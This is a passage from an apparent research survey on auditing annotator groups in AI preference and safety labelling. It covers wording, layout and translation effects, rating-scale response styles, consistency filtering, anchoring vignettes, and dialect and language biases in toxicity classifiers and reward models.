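The usual method is to test each question against the rest, drop those that fail, recompute the score and repeat until the set stops changing. This works when most questions are sound, but not when most are biased in the same direction, which could easily happen if one translator handled the whole questionnaire. Evidence from outside the ratings is a better basis for comparing the groups, such as interviews in which both groups explain a question in the same way, or questions whose right answers the auditor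 already knows.

Even a well-anchored test cannot show that a flagged question is faulty. Suppose two groups agree on how insulting and how threatening a joke about a prophet is, but one is much more likely to call it harmful. The test will flag the question, but the reason may be either that one group reads "harmful" as "physically dangerous" or that the other sincerely counts blasphemy as a harm. The group differences in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings, are ambiguous in the same way. Annotators with more exposure to online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. People who have seen a lot of abuse may use "harmful" more broadly, or they may better understand its effects.

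### Experiments on screens and order

Layout can also change how people interpret a question, as the tweet experiment mentioned earlier showed. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results for 917 annotators in the United States, who each used one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
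| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who saw both labels at once may have ticked one and moved on, or they may have thought carefully about the difference between the labels. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

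The differences carried over to the models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. For offensive language, accuracy (averaged over the two classes) ranged from 77 percent with the single-screen labels to 80 percent with those from the third layout in the table. The models' predictions differed more than these accuracies suggest. Models trained on the four split layouts agreed closely with one another, with an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90, but less with the single-screen model, at 0.68 to 0.75. Because the test labels came from the same five layouts, these results don't show which layout is best, and Kern and colleagues don't say which is. They suggest varying the layout within a dataset. Varying it at random also helps an audit, because it keeps layout from being correlated with group. If one group worked mostly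 on phones that showed one question at a time and another on laptops that showed everything, a gap of seven points could appear with no difference in opinion.

The order of the items matters too. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results from an earlier experiment with 1,007 annotators, in which 51 percent of labels for moderately hateful tweets were "hate speech" when milder tweets came first, but only 33 percent when worse ones did. The decline in flagging over a whole session, mentioned earlier, was small, according to *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that the study's design could not show why it happened. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described a contrast effect, in which texts seemed less subjective after several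 very subjective ones in a row.

Shuffling the items for each annotator turns most of this into random noise, but it doesn't remove differences between annotators' queues. If a platform sends most of the extremist material to one group, that group may come to judge ordinary insults more leniently than a group that sees milder material, and the gap between them would look like a difference in values.

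Kern and colleagues left it to later work to test whether layout affects some groups more than others, but they note that similar effects in surveys differ across cultures.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) come closer to an answer in *Activating the Annotator*, which tests a different change to the instrument. Before labelling ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, 60 of their 104 annotators had a short conversation with an AI interviewer about their own experience of the topic. The conversation raised their harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The rise was 0.40 points among people recruited for having no direct experience of the topic and 0.28 among those who had it. With so few annotators, chance could easily produce that 0.12-point difference. Because the posts were written to provoke different readings, Munir and colleagues regard the effects as an upper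 bound. Nobody yet knows how much these instrument effects vary by group, so an auditor should not assume that they are equal.

### Translation, second languages and specialist terms

Language is the most likely reason for one group to read a question differently from another. Beck describes a study of annotators in the United States in which non-native English speakers labelled significantly fewer English tweets as hateful than native speakers did. In another study in his review, researchers trained separate models on native and non-native speakers' labels of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The models trained on native speakers' labels detected a significantly larger share of the attacks.

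Missed slang and sarcasm would explain both results, but so would different norms about rudeness, because first language is a proxy for culture as well as reading skill. An auditor could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of each group a short note explaining the slang. If the gap closes among those who get the note, comprehension was the problem.

Translating the instructions can change the question. A German translator could render "harmful" as *schädlich*, which suggests damage, for instance to health, or as *verletzend*, which suggests hurt feelings. Either choice would change which responses German annotators flag, and the change would look like a difference of opinion between Germans and Americans. Comparing the two groups cannot show which it is, because both the language and the people differ. A better design randomly assigns bilingual people to one language, as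 a 2020 survey experiment with English- and Spanish-speaking Latino respondents did. Any gap between the two versions must then come from the wording, although bilingual people may understand a poor translation better than others would.

Direct evidence on translated labelling instructions is much harder to find than evidence on second-language reading. Kern and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, Munir and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States or Canada, and both experiments used English. OpenAI's survey of 19 countries avoided translation by requiring participants to read English, so the problem of reading in a second language remains.

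Specialist terms can confuse native speakers as well. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave zero to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers treat this as a judgement made up on the spot from the surface wording. But the annotator may simply not have known what suppressing an automatic shutdown would do, and read the second request as a question about efficiency. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. If a lack of technical knowledge caused some of these differences, the error will be larger in groups with less technical education.

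### Repairing the question

Cognitive interviewing is the most direct way to check how people understand a question. An interviewer asks people to explain in their own words what the question means and how they arrived at their answers, and the designers revise the wording until most people understand it the same way. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that survey teams spend weeks or even months drafting and testing questions, and they think labelling instructions would benefit from the same process.

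Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews with 10 to 20 annotators, which is enough only if that many come from each group. If a fifth of a group misreads the question, ten interviews with its members have an 89 percent chance of including at least one person who misreads it. If only four of the ten interviews are with that group, the chance is 59 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues include interviews and tests for differential item functioning only in their most thorough package of checks, which adds at least 50 percent to the cost of annotation. Their cheapest package adds 5 to 10 percent, but it consists of repeated questions, which cannot detect that groups read a question differently. An auditor with little money can run the interviews without the rest of the thorough package.

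Survey designers try to write questions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, and they put definitions in the question itself because few people open a link or hover over a term to see one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suspect that the same rules would improve labels but know of no research that has tested this. When survey questions list only common examples, respondents tend to leave out the less common cases, so an instruction that illustrates "harmful" with slurs and threats may lead annotators to overlook less obvious kinds of harm.

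Asking about each quality separately is the most thorough way to deal with different readings of "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing broad criteria with narrower ones such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". The developer then has to decide how much each quality counts towards the reward, which each annotator used to decide implicitly. In doing so, the developer can easily impose one group's priorities on everyone.

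Developers should pretest any repair in every group, because a pooled result can hide a failure in one of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can stand in for human annotators and applies it to conversations with safety labels. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators. A test like this can identify the groups where a model fails, but researchers would still need to interview those annotators to learn whether they read the questions differently or disagreed with the models about safety.

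### Repairs that remove real differences

Some repairs change annotators' opinions as well as how they read the question. Sang and Stanton warn that training raises agreement but loses meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. They cite a study in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly aligned their own opinions with it, yet still agreed poorly with one another (an alpha of 0.29). In Munir and colleagues' experiment, the conversation about personal experience lowered agreement from 0.11 to 0.07, while annotators became more likely to justify their ratings from first-hand knowledge. A quality check based on agreement would have counted that as a failure. But lower agreement does not by itself show that the ratings improved. An AI wrote up each conversation as a short first-person story for the annotator to consult, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge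 that the AI may have nudged people towards its own version of their experience.

When the target is individual truth, a repair may explain what the question means but must not suggest how to answer it. One way to tell whether a gap comes from reading or from values is to ask about the separate qualities and then ask which response the annotator would rather receive. Invented figures for the two replies about Parkinson's disease show the pattern to look for:

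| Share choosing response X, the informative one | Group A | Group B, if it only reads "helpful" differently | Group B, if it wants something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more informative? | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Which is more supportive? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Which is more helpful? | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Which would you rather receive? | 75% | 75% | 40% |

If group B only reads the word differently, the developer can define "helpful", or drop the word and train on the last question. But if group B wants something different, an instruction that "helpful" means "informative" would raise its 40 percent towards 90. The groups would agree more, but the reward model would learn to favour information even for people who had asked for comfort.

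## How groups use rating scales and how steadily they answer

Annotators can agree on what "harmful" means and on how harmful an answer is, yet rate it differently because they use the scale differently. A response style is a habit of answering that affects all items alike, regardless of content. A strict style raises every harm rating a group gives, while a fault in one item (differential item functioning) creates a gap between groups on that item alone. The matching test for faulty items therefore doesn't detect response styles.

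### Extreme, midpoint and agreeing styles

People with an extreme style favour the ends of a scale, and people with a midpoint style favour the middle. People with an agreeing style, which survey researchers call acquiescence, tend to say yes to any statement. An extreme style stretches the differences between items, a midpoint style compresses them, and an agreeing style shifts the group's average.

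*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a study of 26 countries. Respondents in Japan agreed least often and chose the midpoint most often. Those in northern and western Europe agreed less than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and respondents in China in how they used the scale. Nationality is therefore too coarse a category for auditing scale use.

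Smith, Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations for *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. About 25 percent of the variance in agreeing and 26 percent of the variance in extreme answering was between groups, and the rest was between people in the same group. The agreement measure used ten statements worded in one direction and nine in the other, so real opinions should largely cancel out. The researchers recruited through social networks and community organisations, so the samples may not represent their cultures. The between-group share could also be much smaller among annotators, as the results of Saakyan and colleagues suggest.

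Differences in how groups use a rating scale can produce what looks like a substantive finding. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a survey of 45 countries in which reported experiences of love rose with economic development and then fell. When they allowed countries to differ in how often people chose the ends of the scale, this curve became about half as strong, and the data no longer ruled out that there was no curve at all.

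### Why leniency cancels in a comparison

The simplest model of a style, which Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* sets out, adds a constant for each rater:

rating = overall average + item's value + rater's constant + noise

Suppose answer X deserves a harm rating of 5 and answer Y a 4. Ines is strict and adds a point to every rating, while Omar is lenient and subtracts one.

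| | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If Omar and Ines both rate answer X one point more harmful than answer Y, they pick the same answer when comparing the two, even if Ines's ratings are always two points higher than Omar's. But if Omar rates only X and gives it a 4, and Ines rates only Y and gives it a 5, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings learns the wrong order. This can happen to whole groups when a platform sends one kind of content mostly to lenient annotators.

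The cancellation fails at the ends of the scale. If X deserved a 7 and Y a 6, Ines would give both a 7, and her ratings would no longer show which she thinks is worse.

An extreme response style multiplies the differences between ratings, so a constant shift doesn't describe it. Suppose half of the annotators think answer X is worse than answer Y by one point, and the other half think Y is worse by one point. If the second half has an extreme style and records a gap of two points, the average rating makes Y worse by half a point. If everyone had picked the worse answer instead of rating both, the vote would have been tied.

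### Errors that comparisons keep

Comparisons remove leniency, but not fatigue, guessing, or a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer appears first. Suppose each annotator in a group picks the first answer without thinking in a fifth of comparisons. If answer X always comes first, all those choices favour X. If the order is random, half of them match the annotator's real preference by luck, so 10 percent of all choices are flipped, which shrinks the group's margin by a fifth. Random order makes the error random instead of favouring X, but a group that more often picks the first answer without thinking still loses influence. Random order doesn't correct a preference for length, because annotators can favour the longer answer in either position.

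There is little direct evidence on whether these errors differ between groups of annotators. In the Pew survey described earlier, listing an option first raised its share of answers more among Hispanic respondents than among all adults, but insincere respondents probably explain part of the difference. The evidence on the other three errors is indirect. *Response styles in factual items* (2016) found that a general response style dominated by extreme answering was weaker among more educated and more literate people. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that older, poorer and less educated Americans agree more often. Both results make it plausible that some groups also take more shortcuts in labelling, but neither comes from people comparing two chatbot answers.

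### Whether higher scores track higher severity

A rater's leniency matters less than whether her scores vary with severity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) calls this responsiveness and proposes two measures of it. Both compare ratings on a 0-to-4 scale with a reference that marks each item safe or unsafe.

The ordering measure (monotonic precision area) asks whether higher scores go with a higher chance that an item is unsafe. For each score, the analyst calculates the share of items with that score that the reference marks unsafe. The measure rewards each rise in this share above the highest level that lower scores have reached, and it penalises falls. Its maximum is 1. Two invented groups show how it works:

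| | Unsafe at score 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Ordering measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Group B | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

Raters in group B use scores of 1 and 3 interchangeably, so a reward model that treats the two scores as different is learning from noise.

The separation measure (weighted recall area) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties add nothing to the measure, so a group that gives most items a 2 will score low on it.

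Response style affects both measures. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, raters who shifted some of their scores downwards kept nearly the same ordering score but lost a good deal of separation. When raters instead gave most items a 0 and gave the severe items random nonzero scores, their ordering score fell but their separation held.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to a dataset of AI-generated images, with raters divided into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender. They first used trained experts who followed written guidelines as the reference. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. The results by type of content are more informative:

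| Ordering measure, expert reference | Sexual | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The Latinx group scored lowest on sexual images but second highest on violent ones. A response style should affect scores on every kind of image, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation. Mishra and colleagues also report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias. For Black raters, the evidence is a combined score of 0.296 against 0.294 for White raters, a difference well within the 0.01 margin of error.

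The ranking changed when the other groups' ratings became the reference. Black groups then had the lowest scores on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines may cover them. They again used the other raters as the reference in a second dataset of 107,620 online comments. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores, and raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores.

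A low score therefore shows that a group's ratings differ from a particular reference, which could be due to careless rating, a different use of the scale or a harm that is missing from the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. They recommend instead selecting the most responsive raters from every group, which keeps each group's share the same. But if the target is individual truth, this still favours the members of each group who agree most with the reference. It is safer to use the measures to choose which items to discuss with a group's members.

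### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

People can also give unsteady answers because they have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions again, their new answers were often only weakly related to their earlier ones. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on decision-making found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so the wording or order of the questions can change the answer.

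Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through constructed preferences, which carry some, to genuine preferences. They add a separate category for measurement failures. They illustrate this scheme with 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models. In each case, the same annotator gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points.

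| Category | Example | One annotator's scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting and a polite reply | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement failure | A model repeats the user's words instead of answering | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

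Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that elicit constructed preferences, and fix the task where measurement fails. They accept that constructed preferences can be worth training on. For example, if an annotator prefers one answer in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference that a model can learn.

One study estimated how often annotators are inconsistent by comparing the scores each annotator gave to pairs of similar items. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

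The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This difference is the basis for the paper's claim that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, rather than varying at random. It is also the basis for the earlier finding that filtering them out flipped 18.6 percent of majority verdicts.

### How well the evidence holds up

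Unsteady answers clearly exist, since no considered view of a greeting produces scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues' estimates of how common they are, and which way they lean, are much less certain.

The 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases partly by whether they could imagine a preference about the content, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is almost true by definition. PRISM participants also scored different models' answers side by side, so a greeting's score could depend on the answers next to it.

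The inconsistency rate for PRISM depends on which pairs are included. It is 19.9 percent in the original set and 54.9 percent in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold but a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. Even in the original set, about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs had responses that were not identical, so some of the score differences may have been justified.

More seriously, the PluriHarms rate of 35.7 percent counts some correct ratings as inconsistencies. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic story about abusing a cat. Annotators correctly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. If those cases are not counted as inconsistencies, the rate falls to about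 20 percent. On the three equivalent pairs alone, 29 percent of ratings differed by more than 15 points, mostly on two pairs about technical subjects.

The 13-point gap is based on a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of her ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of her ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent. But the measure doesn't use repeated or equivalent items. Prompts on one theme can differ in severity, and an annotator who notices the difference will have a higher ratio than one who rates them all 100.

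The upper limit of a rating scale can make strict annotators appear more consistent than lenient ones. Suppose one mild theme has five prompts that deserve ratings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and three severe themes each have prompts that deserve 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A lenient annotator gives those ratings. A strict annotator adds 40 points to each but cannot go above 100, so her ratings for each severe theme are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Her average ratio is 0.35 and the lenient annotator's is 0.48, so she appears more consistent, although both would give the same ratings if asked again. The effect depends on the mix of themes and disappears if mild themes are as common as severe ones. It may not explain the whole gap, but we cannot conclude from the gap that inconsistent annotators are more lenient until someone redoes the analysis with annotators who rate the same prompts more than once.

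The figure of 18.6 percent may overstate how many verdicts flipped when the inconsistent annotators were removed. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The percentage fits the sum of the two in a set of about 150 prompts, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11 percent. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, so the right baseline is the share flipped by random removal rather than zero.

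In a model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, demographics predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics all had small coefficients. This is the most relevant result for an audit by group, and it is reassuring but not conclusive. The estimated difference for Black annotators was 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.11. The standard deviation between annotators was only 0.09, so the data are compatible with a group difference larger than the typical difference between individuals. The model also used the same variance ratio as its outcome, so it provides little evidence about how often annotators in each group would change their answers if they rated the same items again.

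### Repeated items and consistency filters

To measure steadiness directly, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They want at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so each annotator has to label a few hundred items. (A later section explains how to turn agreement on repeats into a flip rate.)

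Twenty repeats per rater are enough to compare groups but not to judge individuals. If raters give the same answer to a repeated item 80 percent of the time, the standard error of that rate is 9 percentage points for one rater and a little over one point for a group of 50.

Filtering individual annotators for consistency can remove far more of one group than another. Suppose a developer keeps only annotators who agree with themselves on at least 16 of 20 repeated items. If every member of group A has a true self-agreement rate of 85 percent, the filter removes 17 percent of the group. If every member of group B has a rate of 75 percent, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, it removes 59 percent. A ten-point gap in consistency produces a 42-point gap in removal, and group B's views lose influence even though three-quarters of its repeated answers agreed.

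Filtering items is often safer than filtering people. Removing greetings and other exchanges that nobody has a preference about doesn't exclude any group's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest adding an "unsure" option and giving inconsistent annotators less weight rather than removing them. This would still reduce a group's influence if its members answer less consistently, so the developer would have to restore the group's total weight afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

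### Changing the scale or standardising the ratings

A longer scale gives people alternatives to the middle and the ends. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, compared five-point and seven-point scales in 16 countries. With seven points, midpoint answers fell from 21.2 to 13.2 percent and extreme answers from 28.2 to 23.2 percent. Much of this drop comes from having more options, since random clicking would put 40 percent of answers at the ends of a five-point scale and 29 percent at the ends of a seven-point one. Differences between countries also shrank, though less in how often people agreed than in how often they chose the midpoint. The two scales went to different students, several years apart, with partly different questions, so the scale may not be the only cause.

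Harzing and colleagues got better results by asking people to rank their top three solutions to a short scenario. Ranking prevents people from agreeing with everything or favoring the ends or middle of a scale, and the resulting country groups resembled established cultural clusters. This supports using comparisons in preference data. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the best answer is excellent or only the least bad, which matters for safety labels. Other formats may replace one response style with another. When Smith and colleagues asked people how similar they were to a described person, instead of how much they agreed with a statement, different kinds of people gave the most positive answers.

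Developers who already have ratings can standardise them within each rater:

standardised rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

If one annotator rates three answers 5, 6 and 7 for harm and another rates the same answers 1, 2 and 3, standardising each annotator's ratings turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This corrects the error if the first annotator is just strict, but deletes her opinion if she really thinks all three answers are harmful. Standardising also distorts the ratings when annotators see different items, because someone who receives only dangerous answers ends up with the same average as someone who receives only harmless ones.

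Survey researchers reduce this risk by estimating a person's response style from many unrelated questions, so that no real opinion would push every answer the same way. Harzing and colleagues note that standardising is advisable only when a questionnaire covers many topics. If annotators only rate harm, the auditor has no such questions to use. The auditor could add some, or reverse half of the harm questions ("How acceptable is this answer?"), since someone who calls the same answer both harmful and acceptable is probably just agreeing with whatever is asked. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible adjustments, because it is rarely clear which is best. If a gap between groups appears under only some adjustments, the auditor should report the results with and without the gap.

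### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short, fixed examples that everyone rates along with the real items. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004. In their survey, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how respondents in each country rated the same fictional citizens.

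For harm ratings, an auditor might write three vignettes: a mildly rude reply, advice to skip a prescribed medicine, and instructions for poisoning a neighbour. Suppose typical members of two groups rate them, along with a real answer, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Rude reply | Skip the medicine | Poisoning | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Group B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

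The two groups' raw ratings of the real answer differ by two points, but both groups place it between the advice about medicine and the poisoning instructions. The auditor replaces each rating with its position relative to the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions (below the first, equal to it, between the first and second, and so on). The real answer is in the fifth position for both groups, so the gap in raw ratings came from how they use the scale.

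This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale the same way for vignettes and real items. This is more plausible in labelling than in most surveys that use vignettes, because annotators judge the same kind of text in both cases, while survey respondents rate fictional characters and then themselves. Annotators may still treat an obvious test item more carefully than the hundredth real one.

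The second, vignette equivalence, is that all groups see the same severity in each vignette. Suppose group B gave the advice about medicine a 2 because its members think skipping a prescription is fairly harmless. Its 3 for the real answer may then mean that they also find that answer less harmful than group A does, and the correction would erase a real disagreement. Vignettes whose severity depends on facts, such as the size of an overdose, are safer than vignettes about insults or blasphemy. Researchers can interview members of each group to check whether they see the vignettes alike. Annotators who rank the vignettes in an unexpected order also need a closer look, because they may have misread one or clicked carelessly, or they may hold a different view of what is harmful.

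## Labels that are less accurate for some groups' speech and records

Vignettes and standardised ratings correct for differences in how annotators use a scale. They don't correct a mistake that every annotator makes about the same people, as in the earlier example of annotators who don't speak the dialect they are judging.

### Misread speech, misleading records and missing expertise

Misreading is the most studied cause of these errors. In African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave the first sentence a score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

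A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They learn from arrests, because nobody observes offences directly. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor, so arrests can be a much worse proxy for some offences than for others. The hospital bills mentioned earlier are a similarly flawed measure of medical need. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that predicted patients' costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose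 care tended to cost less than that of equally sick white patients.

Labellers may also know less about some people's problems. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) cites evidence that women and people on lower incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses, partly because of who takes part in medical trials. Preference data could have the same weakness if, for example, few annotators knew enough about sickle cell disease to spot a bad answer about it.

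The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Speakers of a dialect can relabel tweets written in it, but closer reading can't fix an arrest record, because the entry is correct as a record of an arrest.

### Dialect, from toxicity labels to reward models

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two sets of labelled tweets. The first wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0 and 4.5 percent, respectively, as abusive. An audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent). This is probably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the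 classifier's output matched their labels.

The researchers who built the first dataset searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have brought in many harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. An experiment by Sap and colleagues is better evidence that annotators misread African American English. New annotators judged whether anyone could find a tweet offensive, with "no" counting as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when the task mentioned the dialect. Mentioning it may have helped annotators read the tweets correctly, or made them wary of seeming prejudiced.

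*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate 1,843 comparisons from a standard test of reward models into African American English, including each request and both answers. All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. This doesn't prove that the training labels were wrong, because the models may have seen too little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that automated filters disproportionately remove the dialect from the text used in the first stage of training.

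The translations are another weakness, because the reward models may have penalised the rule-made sentences for being clumsy. All 17 models scored mainstream English above the rule-made dialect, but on 2,365 pairs written by people, six favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. The human-written texts have a different problem, since they were mostly tweets and the models had to score them without a prompt.

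In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) had ten reward models score the same correct answer to each reasoning problem, with the problem written in mainstream English and in African American English. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the direction depended on the task. Pooled scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems, and the effects were at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was clearer in language models' accuracy, which fell by 3.1 points on the dialect versions, compared with 0.04 to 1.2 points when Yang added typing noise or translated the problems into other languages.

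The score gaps that Yang found should matter little in policy training, because it compares answers to the same request, and adding a constant to the score of every answer to a request leaves the trained model unchanged. Mire and colleagues also tested for preferences between answers to the same request, which do affect training. When the request was in African American English, every reward model they tested scored a mainstream English answer above its dialect translation, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on those scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English.

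Random mistakes about dialect conversations would have a less visible effect. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer the better of two answers, but annotators flip 20 percent of their choices at random when the conversation is in dialect. The better answer then wins only 74 percent of the recorded dialect comparisons, and the gap between the two answers' scores is less than half what it should be. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.5, after training it gives the better one 99 percent of the time in mainstream English and 89 percent in dialect. The ranking is correct in both, but dialect speakers benefit less from the training.

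### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

Errors can also make a system too lenient. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four AI judges the same requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81. The AI judges' scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

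A reward model can score answers higher in one language than in another, and the usual test, which checks whether it ranks the better of two answers first, barely detects this. One model ranked 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to all languages, it accepted 23 percent of English answers and 67 percent of Ukrainian ones. A safety filter built this way would let more harmful content through in Ukrainian. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still did worse outside English, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer ones have improved on earlier baselines, but both results come from the ranking test.

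Separate cut-offs for each language help only if the system identifies the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues placed Hindi content inside English text, and a language detector labelled 44 percent of the mixed requests as English. The acceptance rate rose from the intended 50 percent to 75 percent.

### Forcing equal rates on unequal labels

Developers sometimes try to make a classifier fair by requiring the same error rate for every group. For example, they might require a filter for harmful posts to have the same true positive rate (the share of harmful posts it flags) or false positive rate (the share of harmless posts it flags) for each group. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, this requirement can make the filter worse for everyone.

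Wang, Liu and Levy show this with a small example, adapted here to a filter for harmful posts. Groups A and B write the same four kinds of posts. Annotators label all of A's posts correctly but label 70 percent of B's harmless posts as harmful.

| Kind of post | Truth | A's posts labelled harmful / harmless | B's posts labelled harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 0 / 25 | 70 / 30 |
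| 2 | Harmless | 0 / 25 | 70 / 30 |
| 3 | Harmful | 25 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 4 | Harmful | 25 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

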